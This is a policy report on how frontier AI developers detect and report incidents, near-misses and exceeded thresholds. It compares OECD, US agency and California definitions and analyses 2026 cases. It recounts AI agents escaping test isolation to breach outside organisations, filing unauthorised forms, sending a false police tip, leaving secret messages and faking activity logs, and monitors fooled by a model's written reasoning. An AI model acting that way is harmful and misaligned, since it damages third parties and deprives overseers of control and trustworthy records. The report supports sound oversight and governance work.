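# Near-Miss and Threshold-Exceedance Reporting by Frontier AI Developers

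## What counts as an incident, a near-miss and an exceeded threshold

In incident reporting, a company tells a public authority that something has gone wrong with a product or process it controls. Several laws now require this of frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Each law has its own definition of which events are serious enough to report. Near-miss reporting would extend the duty to events that did no damage but could have. Threshold-exceedance reporting would extend it to cases in which a model passes a limit set in advance, whether or not any harm follows. People disagree about these extensions partly because "incident" covers different events in different documents and "threshold" has at least four meanings.

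### From hazard to incident

Suppose a firm uses an AI agent, a model connected to software tools so that it can work through a task by itself, to check incoming invoices against orders. The firm has told the agent not to pay anything, but whoever set up the bank connection gave it permission to send payments as well as read statements. That permission is a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm, even though the agent has not used it and may never do so.

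One night the agent finds an overdue invoice and submits a payment of €40,000 to settle it. The bank's fraud filter blocks the transfer because the payee is unfamiliar, so no money moves and the event is a near-miss. If the bank had known the payee, the money would have left the account and the event would have been an incident. The agent does the same thing in both cases, and the outcome depends on a filter that the firm neither built nor controls.

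The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has proposed definitions that rest on the difference between actual and potential harm. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, drew on a survey of more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and legal instruments. They define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these harms:

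- injury or harm to people's health, including their mental health;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The definition of an AI hazard is almost the same, except that the event or circumstance "could plausibly lead to" one of those harms. Perset and Aranda explicitly classify near misses as hazards, and they count financial loss as harm to property. The loss of €40,000 from the account is therefore an AI incident, while the blocked payment and the unnoticed bank permission are AI hazards.

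The difference between a near-miss and a hazard matters for anyone drafting a reporting duty. A near-miss is an event that happened on a particular date, and someone can write an account of it. A hazard in the OECD's sense may be a standing condition, such as a badly configured permission, and a company can have many of these without knowing it. A law that required companies to report hazards as the OECD defines them would therefore cover much more than a law confined to near-misses.

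The definitions are non-binding drafts, and Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to choose which incidents and hazards to address. They make clear that an incident can happen before a company releases a model, giving the example of training on proprietary material, which could infringe copyright.

### Control incidents and control near-misses

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. They were NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology), the intelligence agency NSA (the National Security Agency) and the cyber defence agency CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency). *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) instead bases its definitions on whether the people running an agent kept control of it, so an event can meet them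 without causing harm.

A control incident, in these definitions, is an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The operator is whoever runs the model at the time and sets its task and limits. These policies, controls or measures, explicit or implicit, must define the scope of the task or keep humans able to oversee it. An incident can occur during development, evaluation or use, whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. A control near-miss is an occurrence that did not result in a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

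In the blocked-payment example, the firm had told its agent not to pay, but the agent submitted a payment anyway. This was a near-miss in terms of harm, but arguably a control incident from the moment the order went to the bank, because the agent had already overridden the firm's instruction. NIST, NSA and CISA list "executing" unauthorised financial transactions as an example of a control incident, so it is debatable whether a failed payment counts. A clearer control near-miss would be a payment order that the firm's own approval step rejected before it reached the bank.

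How an event is classified depends largely on the words "significant" and "compromise", but the agencies' definitions include no measure of either. The agencies name severity scores as an area for future work and in the meantime ask companies to set their own criteria for incidents and near-misses. Two companies could therefore follow the guidance in good faith and classify the same event differently.

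The agencies also distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an AI agent breaks into another company's network without being told to. The older US definition of a cybersecurity incident, which the agencies quote for comparison, also covers events that "imminently" jeopardise a system and imminent threats of a violation of security policy. Some close calls therefore count as incidents under that definition, whereas the new vocabulary has a separate term for them.

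The qualifier "uninstructed" narrows the definition considerably by excluding acts directed by the operator or "any adversarial source". Suppose a fraudster uses a prompt injection, hiding text in an invoice that tells any AI system reading it to pay at once, and the agent obeys. The loss is the same as if the agent had paid uninstructed, but the agencies treat the payment as instructed by the fraudster, and so do not regard it as the primary cause of a control incident. They treat a backdoored model, in which somebody has deliberately planted a hidden behaviour, in the same way. Harmful acts ordered by an operator are also instructed, so they fall outside the definition too.

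Hoefer (2026) defends the distinction in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, arguing that tricking an agent and an agent crossing a boundary unprompted are very different events, though they may produce similar headlines. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga counts the exclusion among the document's blind spots for outside organisations that an agent may harm. Both positions are reasonable, because the cause of an event matters to an engineer who must repair the agent but matters less to someone whose account has been emptied. An operator also may not know at first whether an attacker was involved, so the classification may have to wait for an investigation.

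The agencies' full terms are "SI control incident" and "SI control near-miss", where SI stands for "super intelligence". The definitions are not limited to machines cleverer than people. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications. The order's stated reason is that current systems far exceed what the old name was meant to describe. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which reprinted the order, described its aim as changing the public's increasingly negative view of the technology.

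The order uses "Super Intelligence" (SI) for exactly the technologies that an existing federal statute calls artificial intelligence. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* also concludes that the order changes federal terminology but not the scope of existing law. "SI" in the agencies' definitions can therefore be read as "AI", at least for now. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new statutory definition, so the two terms may later differ in meaning.

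### Four things called a threshold

A harm threshold is an amount of actual damage above which a company must report an event. Perset and Aranda's definition of a "serious AI incident" takes this form, starting at a death or serious harm to health, or at a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. Laws can also set the threshold as a sum of money, which is easy to count. The OECD's companion article, *Name it to tame it*, gives financial loss and the number of people affected as examples of quantifiable harm, and reputational damage as an example that is harder to quantify. Under a threshold of €1 million, the firm that lost €40,000 would have had an incident but would not have to report it. Twenty-five such losses would together reach the threshold, but the firm would not have to report them if the law let it treat each one as a separate event. Perset and Aranda included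 "series of events" in their definitions with this kind of accumulation in mind.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which extra duties begin. A developer may set it in its safety framework, which describes how the company will handle severe risks, or a legislator may set it in law. Testers assess whether a model has reached the threshold. Their result describes the model's abilities, so a model can reach a threshold without anything having gone wrong.

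A control limit is a boundary the operator sets on what a model may do or reach, such as "read the statements but make no payments" or "stay inside this test network". Crossing it is an exceedance, whether or not harm results. A control incident, as the US agencies use the term, will normally involve an exceedance, but a trivial exceedance may not be "significant" enough to count as a control incident.

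Unlike these, the size test concerns the company. It determines which developers a law covers, usually by the computing power used to train a model and the company's revenue. A developer that doesn't meet the test has no duty to report under that law, whatever its model has done.

Each of the four can be crossed without the others:

- Harm threshold: a small company authorises an ordinary agent to pay suppliers, and the agent pays €5 million against a mistaken invoice. The loss is large, yet the model has no dangerous ability, the agent stayed within its permissions, and the company is too small for the law to cover.
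- Capability threshold: in a sealed laboratory, testers ask a model from a small developer to break into a copy of a bank's software, and it succeeds at a level that the developer's safety framework names as dangerous. The model has harmed nobody and has done what the testers asked.
- Control limit: Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. As Hoefer recounts, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. The crossing itself required neither serious damage nor a new level of dangerous ability.
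- Size test: a developer's annual revenue passes the figure in the law on the day it closes its accounts. From then on the law applies to it, although its models behave exactly as they did the day before.

A demand that developers "report exceeded thresholds" is incomplete unless it specifies whether they are capability thresholds or control limits. The authority learns what a model could do when developers report on capability, and what a model did despite its instructions when they report on control limits. In the second case, it may hear about the event long before any damage occurs.

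### Who is involved

Six parties recur in the rules and in the arguments about them.

- The developer trains the model.
- The operator runs the model when the event occurs and sets its task and limits.
- The deployer puts the model to practical use, in its own business or in a product for customers.
- The evaluator tests the model for dangerous abilities or weak controls. It may be a team inside the developer or an outside organisation.
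- The affected third party is a person or organisation that the event reaches and that had no part in running the model.
- The authority is the public body that receives the report.

One company can hold several of these roles. The firm with the invoice agent is both deployer and operator, while the developer of its model may be a company in another country that never sees the payment. A developer is a developer-operator when it trains a model, tests it internally or uses it for its own work, and its staff may then be the only people who witness an event.

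Roles can become unclear when a developer works with an outside evaluator. According to TechRadar, some of Anthropic's test machines had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding between the company and its evaluation partner, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. Third parties outside the test bore the consequences. NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying.

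### Mandatory and voluntary reporting

Under a mandatory scheme, the law sets which events a company must report, to whom and how soon, and usually penalizes failure to report. Under a voluntary scheme, the company decides whether to report and, within limits, how much to disclose. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May 2026 workshop, draws a related distinction. It describes incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated authority about a qualifying event, and information sharing as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society for collective learning.

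US cybersecurity policy provides for both mandatory and voluntary reporting. Under a 2022 law, operators of critical infrastructure would generally have to report a "substantial" cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it had occurred. The word "substantial" sets a harm threshold. The reasonable belief is the reporting trigger, the event or knowledge that starts the 72-hour period, so the period starts later for a company that is slow to notice an incident. The rule that would put this duty into effect was still under White House review on 11 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form*. Meanwhile, CISA encourages voluntary reports from organisations that have no existing duty to report. For AI, the three agencies likewise ask companies to meet any legal duty first and let them decide whether to share near-misses with the government.

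It is easier to decide whether a developer should have to report an event when it causes a large loss or a death, because harm thresholds are meant to cover these outcomes. The decision is harder for the payment that the bank stopped, the visa applications that nobody processed, and the model that reached a dangerous level of ability in a sealed laboratory.

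## How the incidents of 2026 were discovered and reported

In 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into the computer systems of outside organisations. Anthropic's agents also sent government bodies forms that nobody had meant them to send. Nearly all of these incidents happened during model training or testing. The affected organisations had no part in that work, and several learned of the incident only when the developer told them.

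Most of the cases were discovered because Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, noticed an intruder in its systems in July. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents and then searched its records for similar behaviour. Anthropic also searched its records, and the two companies found most of the other cases this way.

The delays occurred before the operator detected the event, between detection and notice to the affected party, and between that notice and public disclosure. An operator that takes months to detect an event probably lacks monitoring, while one that takes weeks to report what it knows has faulty procedures or is reluctant to disclose.

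### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, with some of the usual safeguards switched off and the agents confined to an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. This isolation was the control limit. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents got past it from 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July while looking for the answers to the test. They gained administrator-level access to part of the infrastructure, obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets the company offers to the public.

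Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. It stopped it, informed law enforcement and published an account on 16 July, when it still didn't know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity inside its research systems. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the material the agents had collected, and Hugging Face confirmed that some of these were the ones it had already replaced. OpenAI disclosed its involvement to Hugging Face that day and to the public on 21 July.

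In that first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. The alert of 19 July confirms this, but Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion and disclosed it publicly by then. Nine days after the breach began, OpenAI realised that its agents were probably behind it, partly by comparing findings with Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that the agents had used accounts on four other online services, and said that it was notifying the owners.

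OpenAI had received earlier warnings. Around 26 May, 46 days before the breach, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July responders to another alert found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI took the system offline, tightened some restrictions and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, a day before agents reached the internet again.

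Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes in its report that, with hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. Its staff had detected the precursors, but OpenAI explains that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' messages at the time.

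### What Anthropic found in its old test runs

Anthropic began its own review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and examined 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, models broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic conducted all six with Irregular, an outside firm that builds such tests. The test machines were meant to be isolated from the internet, as the prompts stated, but were connected to it by mistake.

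One model took credentials from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its production data. A second published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems downloaded and ran. It then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's infrastructure. The third model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

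Anthropic identified all three of these events on 24 July, sent notices to the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. It reached two of the three organisations before publication, and neither had noticed anything. The earliest breach happened in April and went undetected for between 85 and 114 days, a range because Anthropic does not give the exact date. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught these events.

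In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside investigator, Anthropic found a set of runs that its first search had missed. One of them contained a fourth breach, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic detected this breach six to eight months after it happened.

When Anthropic disclosed this case in a later assessment, it also revised its account of the earlier ones. It now reported that in the first of them the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. It also withdrew its July explanation, in which it had described the breaches as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. A report filed within days of discovery would have contained that explanation. After further analysis, Anthropic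 concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, discounting evidence that the internet was real, and had acted recklessly to finish the task.

Google's Gemini and a Meta model were also involved in breaches during tests by Irregular. TechRadar reports that Gemini breached three companies in May and that Google confirmed this roughly four months later. Mission Local lists Meta among the developers whose models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' production systems, but does not give a date or describe the damage.

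### The Medicare portal

The longest documented gap between detection and notice was in Australia. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines tried to get figures from a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health scheme. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way around the refusal. It read public and non-public files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI said the material consisted of aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

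Nobody at Services Australia noticed the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs, but OpenAI did not email the agency until 10 September, at least 29 days later. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives the usual figure for the delay between the breach and the email. That figure combines the American date of the breach with the Australian date of the email, and the gap is 83 days in either time zone.

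Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, shows that OpenAI sent its notice of the breach to a mailbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff checked the mailbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September.

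In the meantime, on 16 September, OpenAI had published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, with six example reports that did not appear to include the Australian case. Tom's Hardware notes that the framework puts events that affect third parties on a slower track for security reasons. An affected organisation may welcome that, because early publicity can expose a weakness it has not yet repaired, but this does not explain why the private email took a month.

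### Visa forms, a police tip and rejected code

Later in its review, Anthropic looked for less serious events, and it published the results on 9 October. The results included the 20 visa applications, but Anthropic's account did not name the State Department. The department supplied the numbers, saying that the company had contacted it on 8 October about 19 applications made in August and one made in May.

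The year of the August applications is uncertain. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) places them in 2025 and the single May application in 2026. TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, a Polish report based on coverage by Axios, gives the months without a year, as does Hoefer. Anthropic discovered the October batch of cases in late September. The applications therefore went unnoticed for three weeks to two months if they date from August 2026, or for more than a year if they date from 2025.

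The dates of the false tip to Philadelphia police are much more certain. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated test in which it invented and carried out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page asked for information about an unsolved murder, and the model submitted a message claiming to have seen someone near the scene. The site's spam filter caught the message before any investigator read it. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them.

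Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, after 72 days, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. Anthropic and the police made it public on 9 October. AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. Anthropic also notified the other government bodies concerned and briefed the White House.

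It is less clear what limit the model crossed. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that the model's instructions ruled out creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly rule out submitting forms. If the model broke a rule, it was one Anthropic had not stated. The US agencies' definition of a control incident allows for implicit policies, so the tip could still qualify, but careful people might disagree.

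In another case the operator was a government body, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models. AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* records that on 4 August AISI reported unauthorised actions by the model. AISI counted 19 such actions in 10 of its 122 runs, including an attempt to add malicious code to an open-source project, which the project's maintainer rejected. Because the internet access was intended, the limit the model exceeded was the scope of its task.

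### The dates compared

In the table, detection means the day the operator knew what its model had done. The date in brackets is the day the operator notified the affected party, and a dash means the sources give no usable date or detail.

| Case and operator | Limit crossed | Harm | First to notice | Event to detection | Detection to notice | Notice to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July; OpenAI | Isolation from the internet | Credentials, internal data and private code taken | Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day (20 July) | 1 day |
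| Medicare portal, 18 June; OpenAI | The portal's access blocks | Non-public files read, test file written | OpenAI | Up to 55 days | At least 29 days (10 September) | 14 days |
| Three organisations, from April; Anthropic with Irregular | Intended isolation, missing in practice | Data and credentials taken, records deleted, harmful code run on 15 systems | Anthropic | 85–114 days for the earliest | 3 days (27 July) | 3 days |
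| Fourth Anthropic case, January; Anthropic with Irregular | Intended isolation, missing in practice | Outside systems entered | Anthropic | 6–8 months | – | – |
| Gemini, May; Irregular | – | Three companies breached | – | About 4 months from event to Google's confirmation | – | – |
| Meta model; Irregular | – | Outside systems entered | – | – | – | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 test, reported 4 August; UK AISI | Scope of the task | None known; maintainer rejected the code | UK AISI | – | – | – |
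| 20 visa applications; Anthropic | Practice form only | None known; none processed | Anthropic | 4–5 months for the May form; 3 weeks to 14 months for the others | About 1–2 weeks (8 October) | 1 day |
| False police tip, 18 July; Anthropic | Arguable | None known; spam filter caught it | Anthropic | 72 days | 9 days (7 October) | 2 days |

In every case where the dates allow all three delays to be measured, the longest is the one before detection. A legal deadline that starts when the developer discovers an event would have shortened the 29 days in the Australian case, but not the 72 days in Philadelphia or the roughly three months before Anthropic found the April breach. Late detection may also mean that the victim's evidence is gone by the time a developer calls, because organisations typically keep their logs for 90 days, according to TechRadar.

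The table also shows how much reporting depended on the companies. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, notes that the public learned of the recent incidents only from developers, breached companies, independent researchers and government evaluators. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, while Californian officials said it fell below their state's reporting threshold.

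### Which cases were near-misses

The Hugging Face breach and the two Anthropic cases in which outsiders lost data or credentials were incidents in terms of both harm and control. The Medicare breach was also an incident, though little harm is known. It is hard to classify as a breach of a control limit, because the blocks belonged to Services Australia and not to the agent's operator. OpenAI's statement that its models took actions the company "did not intend" suggests that the agent also breached an implicit limit. The Gemini and Meta cases count as incidents because the models entered other companies' systems, but TechRadar and Mission Local give too little detail to grade the harm.

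The police tip, the visa applications and the rejected code were near-misses in terms of harm. A maintainer rejected the code and a spam filter caught the tip, much as the bank's filter stopped the invoice agent's payment. The operators controlled neither the maintainer nor the spam filter. But the visa applications look like a control incident under the US agencies' definition, because the model left the practice environment it had been told to use. The code submission does too, if AISI's unsanctioned actions count as "significant".

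OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face breach are harder to classify. For Hugging Face they were near-misses, or precursors, because the serious damage came later. But agents had already taken over an internal OpenAI system by 5 July, which is a control incident on any ordinary reading. A reporting rule would catch that event, six days before the breach, only if it covered control incidents and not just harm to outsiders.

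Anthropic's July cases are disputed for another reason. If the models genuinely mistook real companies for part of the exercise they had been told to complete, someone could argue that their actions were instructed and the fault lay in the setup. Anthropic later found that the models' reasoning was biased and reckless, which weakens that argument. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate, so the classification could change again.

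### Undisclosed events and uncounted runs

Nobody outside the companies knows how many events they have found but not disclosed. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly admitted containment failures, and warned that the other companies' silence did not mean nothing had happened. Gemini had breached three companies two months earlier. Casar asked Anthropic how many times in the past year one of its internal models had acted outside its authorised environment, and whether the company had told anyone. He said Anthropic's reply did not address the question.

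Outsiders have found some events without a developer's help. Mission Local cites reporting by Reuters that tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian report that draws on Bloomberg, mentions a failed attack on the US Education Department's website. Transluce, an outside research lab, recorded this near-miss and thought the agents involved were probably OpenAI's. The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar estimates that the four developers' agents have taken unauthorised actions in more than 80 cases, against roughly 30 that the companies have disclosed, but the article gives no method for the estimate.

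The number of uneventful runs is just as uncertain, and without it nobody can work out how often such events occur. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. The two rates are not comparable. AISI gave its model internet access on purpose and counted any unsanctioned action, while Anthropic was looking for break-ins, mostly in runs where the model never got online.

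Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. The search found the four known breaches again and no others as severe. This is by far the largest count available, but it depends on an AI model recognising misbehaviour in another model's transcript. When Anthropic tested a different set of new monitors on the earlier breaches, they missed the one by Claude Mythos 5 because they accepted the claim in its written reasoning that its surroundings were simulated and nobody was being harmed.

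## What current law obliges developers to report

California's law on frontier AI was in force throughout 2026, but state officials concluded that it did not oblige OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. The law requires developers to report four kinds of event. Three require actual harm, and the fourth requires a model to have deceived its developer in a way that suggests a risk of catastrophe. The EU's rules are also based on harm, but their threshold for reporting is much lower. New York and Illinois have followed California's approach, and the United States has no federal equivalent.

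### California's four reportable events

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and other material changes to the model. A frontier developer must report every "critical safety incident" involving its frontier models, and the law defines that term as any of these:

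- Weight theft: unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or copying them, that results in death or bodily injury. The weights are the numerical parameters that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs.
- Catastrophic harm: harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- Loss of control: losing control of a model, where this causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception: a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

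A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or engages, without meaningful human oversight, in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

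These harm thresholds produce odd results. The loss-of-control clause covers any bodily injury, but property damage counts only under the catastrophic-harm clause, and only above $1 billion. A developer would therefore have to report a model that escaped its control and slightly injured one person, but not one that escaped and destroyed $900 million of property without hurting anyone, unless the deception clause applied.

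### When deception is reportable

The deception clause is the only one that can apply before anyone is hurt, so it is the closest SB 53 comes to near-miss reporting. But it is much narrower than the US agencies' definition of a control near-miss. For example, it does not cover an agent that crosses a control limit by openly leaving its test network, because the agent has not deceived anyone.

The deception must also be directed at the developer. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5, the institute was the operator and Anthropic was the developer. On its plain wording, the clause would not cover a model that hid its actions from the institute alone, without subverting Anthropic's own controls or monitoring. It also would not cover a model that deceived only a customer.

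The exception for evaluations is also limited, covering only behaviour that the test was designed to elicit. If a developer tests whether a model will falsify its activity log when it thinks nobody is checking, and the model does, the developer need not report it. The exception would not apply if the model falsified its log during a test of its programming skill.

The developer would then have to decide whether the falsified log "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". SB 53 does not specify how to measure this. One engineer might see the log as strong evidence that the model could evade control in more dangerous circumstances, while another might see a clumsy attempt to get a better score. The developer usually holds the only record of the event, so whether the state hears about it depends, at least at first, on the developer's own judgment.

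### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold

At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Three of the four kinds of event are easy to rule out under the text. Nobody is known to have died or suffered bodily injury, so the provisions on weight theft and loss of control do not apply. Nothing in the published accounts suggests damage approaching $1 billion, so the catastrophic-harm clause does not apply either.

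The deception clause is harder to rule out. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. If they did this to mislead OpenAI's monitoring, it looks like a deceptive technique against the developer. METR published its findings in late August, after the hearing, so Snow's statement does not show how the state would have judged them.

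Even then, the breach would have to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. There is a serious argument that it did, because around 700 agents joined an attack on another company, and a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight is one kind of conduct named in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. But the agents were looking for test answers, and stealing credentials falls far short of causing 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The officials' conclusion is defensible, but the law's wording does not require it.

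Several summaries of SB 53 differ from its text:

- KQED reported in July that the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. This leaves out the deception clause.
- KQED also reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local described all the reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation. The exception appears only in the deception clause and covers only tests designed to elicit deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. If the breach had injured someone through a loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report it despite the test.
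- San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* counted three categories that require injury or death. Property damage above $1 billion is enough for catastrophic harm. The article was about whistleblowers, and the separate definition in that part of the law is wider still: there, weight theft can also qualify through property damage alone.

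### Deadlines, recipients and penalties

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing on 11 September 2025, gave the period in its opening summary as 15 days "of the incident". Under the enacted wording, the 85 or more days Anthropic took to discover the earliest of the three breaches it disclosed in July would not count towards the deadline.

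If a developer finds that a critical safety incident puts anyone in immediate danger of death or serious injury, SB 53 requires it to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. This duty applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, and the loss-of-control clause is not satisfied until someone is injured. If a developer loses control of a model and realises that someone may die within the hour, it would have every reason to call the police, but SB 53 would not clearly require it to do so unless the event qualified as a critical safety incident in another way.

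The report can be short. The state's reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. If Anthropic's breaches had been reportable, the July explanation that it later withdrew could have stayed on file uncorrected.

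SB 53 does not require the developer to notify the organisation its model has harmed. The Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the office must publish an anonymised, aggregated annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. If the Medicare breach had been reportable in California, OpenAI could have complied fully with SB 53 without Services Australia learning of the breach.

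Only the state's Attorney General can sue over a missed report. The civil penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and applies only to a "large frontier developer", one whose annual revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty if they fail to do so.

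A large developer can also incur the penalty by breaking its own published safety framework. A promise in the framework to report near-misses to the state would therefore be enforceable, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to leave it out.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". An absence of reports would not show whether companies are complying, because a company that concealed a reportable incident would have filed nothing, just like a company that had none.

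### The wider definitions California dropped

California's first attempt at such a law started from risk instead of harm. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a reportable event as "an incident that demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The incident had to increase the risk in one of four ways:

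- a model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request;
- the theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of model weights, or unauthorised access to them;
- the "critical failure of technical or administrative controls";
- unauthorised use of a model to cause or materially enable a critical harm.

The developer would have had to report an incident to the Attorney General even if it had caused no injury or damage. The deadline would have been 72 hours after the developer learned of the incident or learned enough to reasonably believe that one had happened.

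Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In the passages of his veto message that KQED and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quote, he objected to regulating only the largest and most expensive models and asked for rules based on evidence of how AI systems were developing. He did not criticise the bill's definition of an incident in either passage.

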